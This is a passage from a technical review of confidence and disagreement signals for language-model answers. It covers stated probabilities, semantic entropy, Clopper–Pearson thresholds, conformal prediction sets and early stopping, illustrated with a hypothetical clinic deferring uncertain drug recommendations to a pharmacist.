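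The table gives the average AUROC of the two methods that reword the question, SPUQ and Inverse-Entropy, alongside some alternatives. A dash means Wang and Zhang didn't report a result for that method and format.

| Method | Open answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| SPUQ (rewording) | 0.776 | – |
| Inverse-Entropy (rewording) | 0.756 | – |
| Semantic entropy (resampling) | 0.761 | 0.692 |
| SelfCheckGPT (resampling) | 0.783 | – |
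| Stated percentage, one run | 0.722 | 0.758 |
| Stated probabilities for several answers, one run | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| Stated probabilities for several answers, five runs | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| DiNCo (agreement and stated percentages) | 0.817 | – |
| SteerConf (agreement and stated percentages) | 0.826 | 0.765 |
| UF Calibration (multiple choice only) | – | 0.856 |
| T3 (multiple choice only) | – | 0.858 |

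For open answers, rewording did about as well as resampling, and neither clearly beat a single well-designed request for confidence. The request asks the model to list several possible answers, include "none of the above", and give them probabilities that add up to 1. Considering the alternatives seems to make these probabilities more informative than a percentage for one answer alone. Repeating the request five times improved the results further, but this version also uses disagreement, since answers that differ between runs lower the final confidence.

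The gap between SPUQ and semantic entropy depended on the model. Across the three open datasets, SPUQ averaged 0.769 for GPT-5-mini and semantic entropy 0.717. For Qwen3-4B, they were nearly equal, at 0.767 and 0.769. The two methods also compare answers differently, so rewording alone doesn't explain the gap for GPT-5-mini.

SteerConf had the highest average for open answers, and it also changes the input. It asks the same question under instructions that push the model to be more cautious or more confident, then calculates

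confidence = average stated percentage × steadiness of the percentages × agreement share

The instructions are harmless input changes, but they can distort the model's confidence scores. On CoQA, the most cautious instruction apparently made GPT-5-mini give confidence scores that were far too low, and they were off by 44 points. Recalibration could correct much of this error.

The best multiple-choice methods use the list of options. T3 has the model argue for each option, then weigh the arguments and give probabilities. UF Calibration combines the spread of repeated answers with a test of how firmly the model holds to its choice. The test replaces the chosen option with "all other options are wrong" and checks whether the model picks that option again. This edit isn't harmless, because it changes the right answer whenever the model's first choice was right.

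Wang and Zhang didn't test rotated options, so the low score for semantic entropy on multiple choice is only weak evidence about the clinic's method, which rotates the options between runs.

Small AUROC differences in the table are not enough to show which method is better. GPT-5-mini made only about 22 errors on CoQA in some runs, so the confidence interval around each AUROC is wide.

### Confidence scores on medical questions

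Bentegeac and colleagues prompted nine models to answer about 2,500 MedQA questions with only a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. They compared this stated confidence with the token probability of the chosen letter. Stated confidence was nearly always above 80, and was typically 100 for GPT-3.5. Token probability had a higher AUROC for every model, ranging from 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence.

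GPT-4o was the most accurate model, at 89%. Its published rates imply the following results per 1,000 questions at the thresholds that best separated right from wrong answers:

| | Stated percentage | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Questions deferred | 384 | 283 |
| Errors caught, out of 110 | 81 | 96 |
| Error rate among released answers | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Referrals per error caught | 4.7 | 2.9 |

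Token probability caught more errors with fewer referrals. These figures are somewhat too favorable because Bentegeac and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same questions. The token threshold rounds to 100%, so the software would have to keep several decimal places to apply it.

They didn't test disagreement, which they considered too slow and expensive for clinical use, so we can't tell from the study whether token probability works better. The models also answered without reasoning first. After a long chain of reasoning, the final letter mostly repeats a conclusion already in the text, so its probability may reveal little about whether that conclusion is right. Althoubi found that for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, a higher answer probability was associated with right answers when reasoning was off and with wrong ones when it was on. With a threshold set in one mode, the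 model would defer on the wrong cases in the other.

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 2,000 MedMCQA questions each, 100 from each of 20 specialties. The models gave their confidence as a percentage in a second call.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
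| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

GPT-5's accuracy varied between specialties with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so an equally accurate model that gave its confidence as "91%" every time would have had an average error of at most about 0.04, lower than the measured 0.06. By the same calculation, a constant score would have had a lower error for all six models. Part of the measured error comes from chance, because sorting 100 answers into several groups leaves few in each. Boie and colleagues report no AUROC, so their results can't show whether these percentages would help a clinic decide which cases to defer.

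Average calibration error varied by specialty, from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. A hospital that uses the models' stated confidence percentages should recalibrate them by department if it has enough cases.

Results on patient records were much worse. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) gave Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients and asked about sepsis, arrhythmia and heart failure. AUROC here measures how well a score separated patients with the condition from those without it. The average AUROC was 0.499 for token probabilities and 0.509 for stated percentages, no better than guessing. The token probabilities stayed between 0.323 and 0.337, so they hardly depended on the patient.

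A conventional classifier trained on the same records did better at all three tasks. Another classifier, trained on the language models' internal activity, nearly matched the conventional one for sepsis. That activity therefore contained useful information from the records that neither confidence score captured. Both models are old, but the study is a reason not to assume that a score that works on exam questions will also work on charts.

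### Combining signals

Combining two scores can be worthwhile if they miss different errors. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, begin with stable errors. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, many right and wrong answers shared a semantic entropy of zero. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity gave those answers different scores, often with higher risk for the wrong ones.

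They combined the two with a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each score, and tested it on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.844 for entropy, 0.888 for the classifier and 0.910 for both together. But across all 12 pairs of model and dataset, the combination had a lower AUROC than semantic entropy alone in seven:

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Combination |
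|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.826 | 0.839 |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 0.760 | 0.744 |
| MedicalQA (medical exams, open answers) | 0.702 | 0.691 |

The paper's results support its claim of a general improvement more strongly against its weaker baselines, such as token probability. In seven of the 12 pairs, the combination also had lower selective risk than semantic entropy when averaged over all levels of coverage. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

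The way the combination was trained may explain some of the losses. The regression learned its weights from the same 700 questions used to train the classifier. A classifier usually looks more accurate on questions it has already seen, so the regression probably gave it too much weight. A team that tries this should fit the weights on questions the classifier hasn't seen.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, adds paraphrase stability to a composite score for questions with supporting documents:

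score = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

A is the rate of agreement across three runs, P is the similarity of the answers after a paraphrase, and C is the share of the answer's words that appear in the documents. The system withholds an answer if the score exceeds 0.55.

When two documents contradicted each other, the rule missed seven of the ten cases with both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The models picked one document's answer and kept to it, which made agreement, paraphrase stability and word overlap all look good despite the contradiction. Even the lowest values reported for those cases, 0.67 for A, 0.46 for P and 0.26 for C, give a score of 0.54, just under the threshold.

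In a larger test, the rule withheld 98% to 100% of answers to 100 questions that came without documents. Hintsanen counted every answer as an error, so a system that never answered would have achieved 100%. Without documents, C is zero. If the three replies also count as three different answers, the score is at least 0.556 however stable the paraphrases are, so the rule may have withheld many answers just because their wording varied.

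The rule did worse on the main 50-question test than simply instructing the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. Adding the rule to the instruction changed nothing overall for GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini and corrected one more case for GPT-3.5. Hintsanen didn't test the score without P, so there is no evidence that paraphrase stability contributed.

#### Whether the gain holds on new data

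The evidence for learned combinations is weak here. Phillips and colleagues tested theirs on new questions, but from the same datasets that had supplied the training questions. Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals on competition mathematics and found no gain on his other tests. (None of his 280 confidence-weighted combinations beat plain voting either, though that concerns which answer to choose rather than which to defer.)

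Fixed formulas such as SteerConf's have no learned weights that could overfit one dataset, and SteerConf did well on all three open datasets. It lost its advantage on multiple choice, where it scored 0.765 and averaging ordinary stated percentages over five runs scored 0.809. A team should keep a combination only if it beats the best single score on cases not used to build it, preferably from a later month or another department.

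### Which signal to try first

The best starting point depends on what the provider reveals and how many calls the team can afford. These suggestions are for models that the team hasn't yet tested on its own cases:

| Access and budget | Multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, one call | Stated probabilities for every option | Stated probabilities for several answers and "none of the above" |
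| Token probabilities, one call, no reasoning | Probability of the chosen letter | Token probability, read in the original prompt |
| Text only, five or more calls | Rotated options, with stated probabilities in each run | Stated probabilities, averaged over resampled answers |
| Model weights and several hundred labelled cases | Disagreement plus a trained classifier | Disagreement plus a trained classifier |

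With a reasoning model, the team should start with the text-only rows even if token probabilities are available. It should use the probability of the final answer only after checking whether higher values go with correct or incorrect answers.

With four options, text-only access and eight runs per question, the clinic can collect two signals from the same runs. In each run, the model gives a probability for each of the four drugs, and the software records the top choice and the probabilities. Asking for probabilities shouldn't reduce accuracy much, since Wang and Zhang's models averaged 69.2% on open questions when they listed several answers with probabilities and 69.7% when they gave one answer with a percentage. None of these studies tested stated probabilities together with rotated options. The clinic could use its 1,000 past cases to check whether the average probability ranks errors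 better than the agreement share, and whether it is lower for any of the 40 errors on which all eight runs agree.

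## Setting the threshold with selective classification and conformal prediction

A disagreement score ranks the clinic's cases but doesn't set the threshold at which the software should stop releasing answers. Chow's rule sets that threshold from costs. Selective classification and conformal prediction set it from labelled past cases and come with a guarantee about errors. All three can be used with disagreement, because each needs a score, which can be the agreement share, a stated percentage or a combination.

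### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose a pharmacist's review costs 20 and a wrong answer that nobody catches costs 500. Under Chow's rule, the clinic should defer whenever the chance of error exceeds 20/500, or 4%.

Stable answers in the clinic's 1,000 past cases were wrong 4.8% of the time, so at these costs even they should go to the pharmacist:

| Policy | Reviews | Errors released | Total cost |
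|---|---|---|---|
| Release every answer | 0 | 100 | 50,000 |
| Defer unstable cases | 160 | 40 | 23,200 |
| Review every case | 1,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

The last two totals are close, and small changes could reverse their order. The 4.8% estimate is based on 40 errors, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 3.6%. The calculation also assumes that the pharmacist never makes a mistake. If a share h of the reviewed answers is still wrong, a review costs 20 + 500h, and the threshold rises to 4% + h. If the pharmacist gets 1% of the stable cases wrong, the threshold is 5%, and the clinic should release the stable answers.

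### Limiting the error rate among released answers

A hospital may be unwilling to put a number on how bad an error is, and may instead require that at most 5% of released answers be wrong. If it picks the loosest threshold that met this target on past cases, the error rate on new cases may exceed 5%, because some thresholds meet the target by luck and the search for the loosest one favours them.

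Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, aim for a stronger guarantee. With a chosen confidence, such as 95%, the true error rate among released answers must be no higher than the target. The confidence refers to the random sampling of past cases. If many clinics followed the procedure at 95% confidence, each with its own sample, at most 5% of them would get a threshold whose true error rate was above the target.

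The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect labelled cases that the team didn't use to choose the input changes or to build the score.
2. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
3. For each threshold, count the accepted cases, n, and the errors among them, w.
4. Calculate an upper confidence limit on the true error rate.
5. Use the loosest threshold whose limit is at or below the target. If there isn't one, release nothing.

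The usual limit in step 4 is the Clopper–Pearson limit. It is the error rate at which a sample of n cases would contain w or fewer errors only 5% of the time. Statistical software calculates it from the beta distribution:

limit = BetaInv(0.95; w + 1, n − w)

For the clinic's 40 errors in 840 stable cases, this bound is BetaInv(0.95; 41, 800), or about 6.2%. The clinic therefore can't claim an error rate below 5% at this confidence, even though it observed 4.8%. To do so, it would need at most 31 errors in the 840 cases, or more than 20,000 stable cases with the same observed rate. Even with no errors, a clinic needs 59 accepted cases to support a 5% limit and 299 to support a 1% limit.

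#### Correcting for several thresholds

Each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, so a team that tries several thresholds is more likely to get at least one limit that is too low. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of thresholds. With four thresholds, each limit then uses 98.75% confidence instead of 95%. The table shows the corrected limits for the clinic's past cases.

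| Release when at least | Cases released | Errors | Observed error rate | Limit for one threshold | Limit corrected for four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 runs agree | 840 | 40 | 4.8% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| 7 of 8 agree | 920 | 60 | 6.5% | 8.0% | 8.6% |
| 5 of 8 agree | 970 | 80 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 10.4% |
| Any number agree | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 11.7% | 12.3% |

For a 10% target, the uncorrected limits would let the clinic release an answer when five of eight runs agree, while the corrected limits require seven.

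The seven-of-eight rule still releases 80 answers with a 25% error rate, because the 840 stable answers bring the average error rate down. Chow's rule applies its threshold to each group of cases separately, so it would defer those 80 at any threshold below 25%. A limit on the average error rate therefore doesn't ensure that each released answer is worth releasing.

#### Results on language models

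Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, tested this approach on seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their score was semantic entropy over ten samples. They set the threshold on a random half of the questions, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives their results on CommonsenseQA for a 5% target with the Clopper–Pearson limit. The last two columns are averages over the splits that produced a threshold.

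| Model | Error rate without deferral | Splits that produced a threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17% | 100 | 66% | 4.4% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 18% | 100 | 66% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 100 | 57% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24% | 66 | 18% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 100 | 39% | 4.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 35% | 14 | 4% | 5.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 41% | 0 | – | – |

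For most models, the method kept errors below the target but deferred at least a third of the questions. The weakest models could answer almost none. With a 10% target, Qwen2.5-14B answered 87% of the questions and had a selective risk of 9.2%.

Vicuna-13B exceeded the target in the few splits that produced a threshold. In those splits, the first half of the data probably contained unusually few errors, leaving more than usual in the second half. The formal guarantee counts a split with no threshold as a success, so it can hold overall even if many of the thresholds a weak model produces are unsafe.

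The experiments also depart from the proof, which covers a fixed list of thresholds and corrects for the number tested. In the experiments, Dong and Shinnou tried every observed score without the correction. They justify this as fixed-sequence testing, which allows a team to skip the correction if it tests thresholds in a preset order and stops at the first failure. But their published procedure continues past failures and keeps the loosest threshold that passes. A team that copies it should add either the correction or the stopping rule.

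The choice of limit can matter as much as the score. Dong and Shinnou also tried a simpler limit, from Hoeffding's inequality:

limit = w/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

δ is the allowed chance that the limit is wrong, such as 0.05. For 40 errors in 840 cases, this limit is 9.0%, compared with 6.2% for the Clopper–Pearson limit. With a 5% target, it gave no threshold for Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA in any of the 100 splits, while the Clopper–Pearson limit gave one in all of them.

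#### Checking what a guarantee limits

Some published guarantees limit a quantity other than the error rate that users see. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) have a model write several programs for each task, run them on generated tests and group the programs that produce the same outputs. Their software refuses a task if no group is large enough or if the semantic entropy of the groups is too high. They set these thresholds with Learn Then Test, which also uses labelled cases and corrects for trying several settings.

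They describe the result as a limit on the risk of failing a task the software has accepted. But their formula gives every refused task a risk of zero and averages over all tasks. If the software accepts a quarter of the tasks and fails on 20% of those, the average is 5%. At the clinic, releasing only stable answers gives a risk of 4.0% by this measure, because it divides the 40 errors by all 1,000 cases instead of the 840 released.

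Guaranteeing an error rate also requires data on which past answers were wrong. *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) reports 77.0% coverage at a 2% risk. Its score compares the model's token probabilities with those of a simple baseline. The published formula for the threshold uses only the average and spread of that score on past cases. It includes neither the 2% target nor any record of which answers were right. The formula would give the same threshold if every answer had been wrong, so it can't guarantee an error rate, although the score may still rank cases well.

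#### Training the model to abstain

A developer can also train a model to decline questions instead of applying a threshold to its answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared the two approaches at equal coverage. The training methods they tested included TruthRL, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and scores abstentions in between.

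TruthRL had a lower selective risk than a threshold on the original model, mainly because the training had improved its answers. Averaged over nine combinations of model and dataset, the original model would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined. A semantic entropy threshold was just as good at choosing which questions to decline, at 84.6%. When Zhang and colleagues trained the models for accuracy alone and then applied a threshold to a classifier of their internal activity, selective risk was 1.5 points lower than with TruthRL.

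This is a reason to keep the decision to defer outside the model. A clinic can adjust a threshold when its costs or staffing change, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when Zhang and colleagues retrained it with different rewards for abstaining.

### Conformal prediction with answer frequencies

Conformal prediction gives each case a prediction set, a list of candidate answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. The clinic can release the answer when the set holds one drug and defer when it holds more than one or none. *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023) is an early application to language models. Later studies, such as *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (Yang and Liu, 2025), use how often each answer appears in repeated samples, so the method works without token probabilities.

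The common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows with answer frequencies:

1. For each of n labelled cases, calculate a score s, which is one minus the share of runs that name the right answer. If seven of eight runs name it, s is 0.125.
2. Choose the miss rate α. For a set coverage of 95%, α is 0.05.
3. Sort the n scores from low to high and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
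4. For a new case, include every answer for which one minus its share of the runs is at most q.

If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 scores. The chance that it falls at or below position k is therefore at least k/(n + 1), and step 3 chooses k to make this at least 1 − α. A poor score makes the sets larger, but they still contain the right answer at the chosen rate.

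To apply this to the clinic, suppose that all eight runs named the right drug in 800 of the 1,000 past cases, and four to seven runs named it in another 100. Three runs named it in 15 cases, two in 20 and one in 25. No run named it in the remaining 40 cases, which are the stable errors.

| Target set coverage | Position in the sorted scores | Runs naming the right drug at that position | Drugs in each set |
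|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 901 | 3 | Those named in at least 3 runs |
| 93% | 931 | 2 | Those named in at least 2 runs |
| 95% | 951 | 1 | Those named in any run |
| 97% | 971 | 0 | All four |

With a 95% target, a prediction set contains a single drug only if all eight runs agree. Conformal prediction therefore results in the clinic's original rule, which was to release unanimous answers and defer the rest.

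#### Right answers that never appear

The 97% target fails because of the stable errors. The right drug never appeared in 4% of the cases, and position 971 falls among them. The score there is 1, so q is 1, and a drug needs no support to enter a set. Every set then holds all four drugs, even when eight runs agree, and every case goes to the pharmacist. To cover the right drug often enough, the clinic would have to include drugs that no run named, and it can't tell from answer frequencies which cases need them.

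The software can't list every possible free-text answer, so *API Is Enough* (2024) gives a past case an infinite score if the right answer never appeared among the samples. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Beyond Surface Statistics* and work out that the lowest miss rate the method can then guarantee is almost exactly the share of past cases that get an infinite score.

Other studies removed such cases from the calibration data, the past cases used to set the threshold. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object to this in *SConU*, and the clinic example shows why. Without the 40 stable errors, a 97% target would use position 933 of 960, and each set would hold the drugs named in at least two runs. Those sets would look informative but contain the right drug in only 935 of the 1,000 original cases, or 93.5%. The clinic can't remove stable errors from its live cases because it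 doesn't know which ones they are.

The lowest possible miss rate can be high on medical questions. In *SConU*, ten samples from Qwen2.5-14B did not include the right answer on about 33% of MedMCQA questions, although each question had only four options. Sets built from those samples could therefore cover the right answer on at most about 67% of questions.

*Beyond Surface Statistics* reports a very different result for the same model and test. With 20 samples, the sets missed the right answer on only 8.5% of questions. The sets contained only sampled answers, so the samples lacked the right answer on at most 8.5% of questions. Wang, Kuang and colleagues say their sampling procedure is the same as the one in *SConU*, and ten extra samples seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. A team should measure how often the right answer is missing from the samples on its own cases before it chooses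 a target.

#### Results with sampled frequencies

Yang and Liu sampled 20 answers per question from six open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They first compared entropy calculated from answer frequencies with entropy calculated from token probabilities. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting errors.

| Test | Answer frequencies | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.673 | 0.661 |
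| MMLU-Pro | 0.658 | 0.654 |
| MedMCQA | 0.626 | 0.618 |
| MedQA | 0.598 | 0.599 |

Frequencies did about as well as token probabilities, but neither separated right from wrong answers well. Yang and Liu then built prediction sets for eight subjects and split each subject's questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. The average miss rate stayed below the target in every subject. Because the score is so weak, this result mostly confirms that the procedure works as the theory predicts. The more accurate models needed smaller sets to reach the same coverage.

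*Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (2025) extends the score to questions with several acceptable answers by adding those answers' frequencies. A clinic could use this when stopping either of two drugs would be reasonable.

#### Set coverage and selective risk

Set coverage counts every case, including those the clinic defers, so a 95% target doesn't mean that 95% of released answers are right. With that target, the clinic's sets would contain the right drug in 960 of 1,000 cases. All 40 misses would be among the 840 sets with a single drug, so 4.8% of released answers would be wrong.

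The difference grows as the system defers more. If a clinic allows misses in 5% of cases and releases half of its answers, all the misses could be among the released answers, and 10% of the released answers would then be wrong. In general, selective risk can be as high as the miss rate divided by the share of cases released.

*SConU* gives actual miss rates for sets of different sizes. On MedMCQA, with answer frequencies from ten samples of Qwen2.5-14B and an allowed miss rate of 34%, the average rates were:

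| Answers in the set | Sets without the right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.9% |
| 2 | 28.7% |
| 3 | 21.8% |

If a clinic had released only the answers from single-answer sets and deferred the rest, about a third of the released answers would have been wrong. A team that needs to limit errors among released answers should use the upper confidence limit instead. Conformal prediction is more useful when the reviewer will see the set. A pharmacist, for example, may find a shortlist of two drugs helpful.

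### What the guarantees average over

Neither guarantee applies to a single patient. Prediction sets that contain the correct answer for 95% of patients overall could contain it for 75% of the tenth with the most complicated prescriptions and a little over 97% of everyone else. *SConU* describes a guarantee for a particular input as unattainable in most practical uses of language models.

Another difference is that the Clopper–Pearson limit adds a safety margin for luck in the past cases, so the threshold is unlikely to be too loose. Split conformal prediction has no such margin and guarantees the right miss rate only on average over many possible samples of past cases. With a 95% target and 100 past cases, the sets' true coverage could easily be 92% or 93%.

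The tests in *SConU* show this spread. On health questions from MMLU-Pro, the standard conformal method with Qwen2-7B had an average miss rate of 10.2% over 100 random splits, close to its 10% target. But the standard deviation was 2.9 points, so the miss rate on a single split was often several points higher. Part of the spread comes from the limited number of test questions.

### When new cases differ from past ones

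Both methods assume exchangeability, meaning that the past cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The assumption fails if the clinic starts seeing different kinds of patients, changes its prompt or switches model versions.

A shift can break the guarantee even if the model behaves as before. Suppose 700 of the clinic's 840 stable cases were routine and included 14 errors (2%), and the other 140 were complex and included 26 (19%). If complex cases rise from a sixth of the stable cases to half, the error rate among stable answers rises from 4.8% to about 10%. That is well above the 6.2% limit, which was calculated correctly for the old mix.

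In one *SConU* test of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, the allowed miss rate was 28%, but the prediction sets missed the right answer 83% of the time when the threshold was set on psychology questions and applied to mathematics questions.

#### Filtering unfamiliar cases

*SConU* adds a filter that declines new cases whose answers are unusually spread out compared with past ones. For each new case it calculates

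p = (1 + number of past cases with at least as much entropy) / (n + 1)

and declines to answer if p is low. If only ten of the clinic's 1,000 past cases had as much entropy as a new one, p would be 11/1,001, or about 1%. With this filter and answer frequencies as the score, the miss rate in the mathematics test fell to 15%.

The filter can't detect an error on an unfamiliar kind of question if the model repeats it every time. If all eight answers about a new drug match, their entropy is zero. Every past case has at least that much entropy, so p is 1, the highest possible value, and the answer passes even if it's wrong. The filter is better suited to shifts that make the model's answers vary.

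*Beyond Surface Statistics* changes the score instead. Half of the score is answer frequency, and the other half measures how much the question reduces the model's uncertainty about its answer at each layer. When the past and new questions came from different subjects, the average miss rate over five models was 11.9% with this score and 14.4% with a stricter version of the *SConU* method. The average set was also smaller, with 1.80 answers instead of 2.17. Wang, Kuang and colleagues present this as an empirical improvement and don't claim that it restores the guarantee.

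#### Shifts caused by paraphrasing

The clinic's own software can cause a shift if it sets the threshold on questions in their original wording but paraphrases live questions. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, using Qwen3-8B on five sets of multiple-choice questions. One of their scores averaged each option's probability over several paraphrases, which loosely resembles counting answers.

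With a 90% target, rewording only the test questions lowered set coverage to between 85% and 88%. Rewording the past questions in the same way brought it back to between 90% and 91%. In theory, rewording only the test questions is safe if a paraphrase of a paraphrase has the same range of wordings as a paraphrase of the original. These results suggest that the rewriting model's paraphrases didn't meet that condition for this score.

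Xin and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity and averaged its output over six paraphrases. This kept set coverage between 92% and 96% when they reworded only the test questions. In a more detailed comparison, the classifier alone cut the average set from 2.89 answers to 1.37. For a fixed classifier, averaging over paraphrases only reduced the average set from 1.36 answers to 1.33, but the sets changed 16% less when the question was reworded.

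For a clinic without access to the model's internals, the simplest protection is to put every past case through the same steps as a live one, including the paraphrasing. If any step changes, the clinic has to rerun the past cases and set the threshold again.

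## Running the signal in a live system

Suppose the clinic's software now handles 1,000 new questions a day, with the same mix of stable, unstable, right and wrong answers as its past cases. Each question goes through six steps:

1. The software asks the original question, translates the chosen letter into a drug name and holds the answer back. A doctor who sees "linagliptin" too soon may act on it before the other runs finish.
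2. It makes the extra runs, starting with the ones that change the input most, such as rotated options.
3. It stops early if the answers so far settle the decision.
4. It calculates the disagreement score for the answer it would release. If a reply is unreadable, it asks again and logs the failure separately.
5. It releases the answer or defers the case, using the threshold set on past cases. If its calls keep failing, it defers.
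6. It records the prompts, raw replies, score, decision and exact model version, and later adds the pharmacist's verdict if there is one.

In *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, Zhang and Fu (2026) propose similar safeguards for software that drafts medical guidelines, including structured logs, version identifiers and checks that block the output when they fail. They haven't tested these proposals.

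### The cost of the runs

Running each of the day's 1,000 questions eight times takes 8,000 model calls. At a deferral rate of 16%, 160 of those questions go to the pharmacist.

If the software makes its calls one after another, it can stop at the first disagreement, because the clinic's rule will defer the case whatever the remaining runs produce. With the runs in random order, a case whose answers split seven to one needs 4.6 calls on average. But the 840 stable cases still need all eight, so stopping early saves less than a tenth of the calls.

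Stopping when the answers agree saves far more. A well-known rule from *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) estimates the chance that the leading answer would stay ahead if sampling continued. After n matching answers and no others, that chance is

1 − (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹

This is 94% after three matching answers and 97% after four, so a rule with a 95% threshold stops after four. The table shows this rule applied to the clinic, with the invented split of unstable cases from the recalibration example.

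| Rule | Model calls | Referrals | Errors released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make eight runs | 8,000 | 160 | 40 |
| Stop at the first disagreement | about 7,300 | 160 | 40 |
| Stop at the first disagreement or after four matching answers | about 3,850 | about 112 | about 53 |

The 13 extra errors come from cases where a later run would have given a different answer. The system also stops after four runs on the 40 stable errors, so it checks them as little as the easiest questions. The 97% is the chance that the answer would win a longer vote, and it isn't evidence that the answer is right.

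Published savings can look safer than this because they are usually judged by the accuracy of the vote. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) cut the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7 and kept accuracy within 0.4 points, and Ding simulated a 60% saving. Four matching answers rarely lose a vote, but early stopping skips the occasional dissenting answer that a deferral rule depends on. *Concise-9B* (2026) uses an even shorter rule, accepting an answer if two runs agree and otherwise drawing a third. In the clinic's 80 cases that split seven to one, the first two runs would match 75% of the time.

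The order of the runs therefore matters, because if the first four resample one prompt, the software may stop before it has changed the input. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) instead checks whether an answer the model reasons out in words matches one calculated by a program it writes. Two matching answers from such different methods are probably better evidence than two from the same prompt, at least for arithmetic.

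Early stopping also makes total computation harder to plan because, as *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) points out, it depends on how many questions stop early. Making all the runs at once avoids this and is faster for the user, but it needs more computing capacity. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) timed a small model that scores all the options in one pass. Using eight option orders instead of one raised its median response time from 36 to 81 milliseconds and cut the number of questions it could handle per second from 42 to 9.

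Another kind of early stopping interrupts a single run. The software prompts the model at intervals for its answer so far, and stops the run once several replies match. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested this in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500. When three replies in a row first matched, the answer was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% when the model finished reasoning. The replies aren't independent, because each one follows from a longer piece of the same reasoning. In a wider test with two models, rewording the request for an answer changed the reply 54% of the time during the first tenth of the reasoning. The clinic's software should let every run finish before counting its answer.

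### What to do with a flagged case

Repeating the eight runs until they agree would defeat the purpose of the flag. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, all eight runs agree about 17% of the time. Within five attempts, the software would release 60% of such cases with no new information about them.

Asking again worked better for Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) in *Honesty over Accuracy*. On logic puzzles, asking again after each abstention raised their model's accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%. But they had trained the model to say "I don't know" by penalising wrong answers, so a clinic using an ordinary model can't expect the same result.

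#### More reasoning

Arana and colleagues had their models reason step by step on the 99 flagged cases and kept the majority answer on the rest. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3%, and the method used 22.5% fewer tokens than reasoning step by step on every case. Correcting all 61 flagged errors and none of the 40 stable ones would give the same accuracy.

The reported 100% accuracy from reasoning about every case is hard to believe, because the same models had scored only 60% to 82% on the MMLU questions. Perhaps the analysis counted repaired answers as right without grading them. More reasoning may well help with flagged cases, but these figures don't show by how much. The answers produced with reasoning also need their own threshold, because Althoubi found that reasoning makes wrong answers match more often.

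More votes without more reasoning can be harmful when the model's most likely answer is wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), two low-compute checks based on a few samples failed to prevent this.

#### Another model

Passing flagged cases to a second model helps only if that model does better on those cases. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), Claude answered the questions on which three Gemini runs disagreed. The combined system scored 82.03, compared with 80.22 for the best single Gemini run. Accepting Claude's answer only when it matched the Gemini majority lowered the score to 79.82, because this rule discarded the answers that could have corrected an error.

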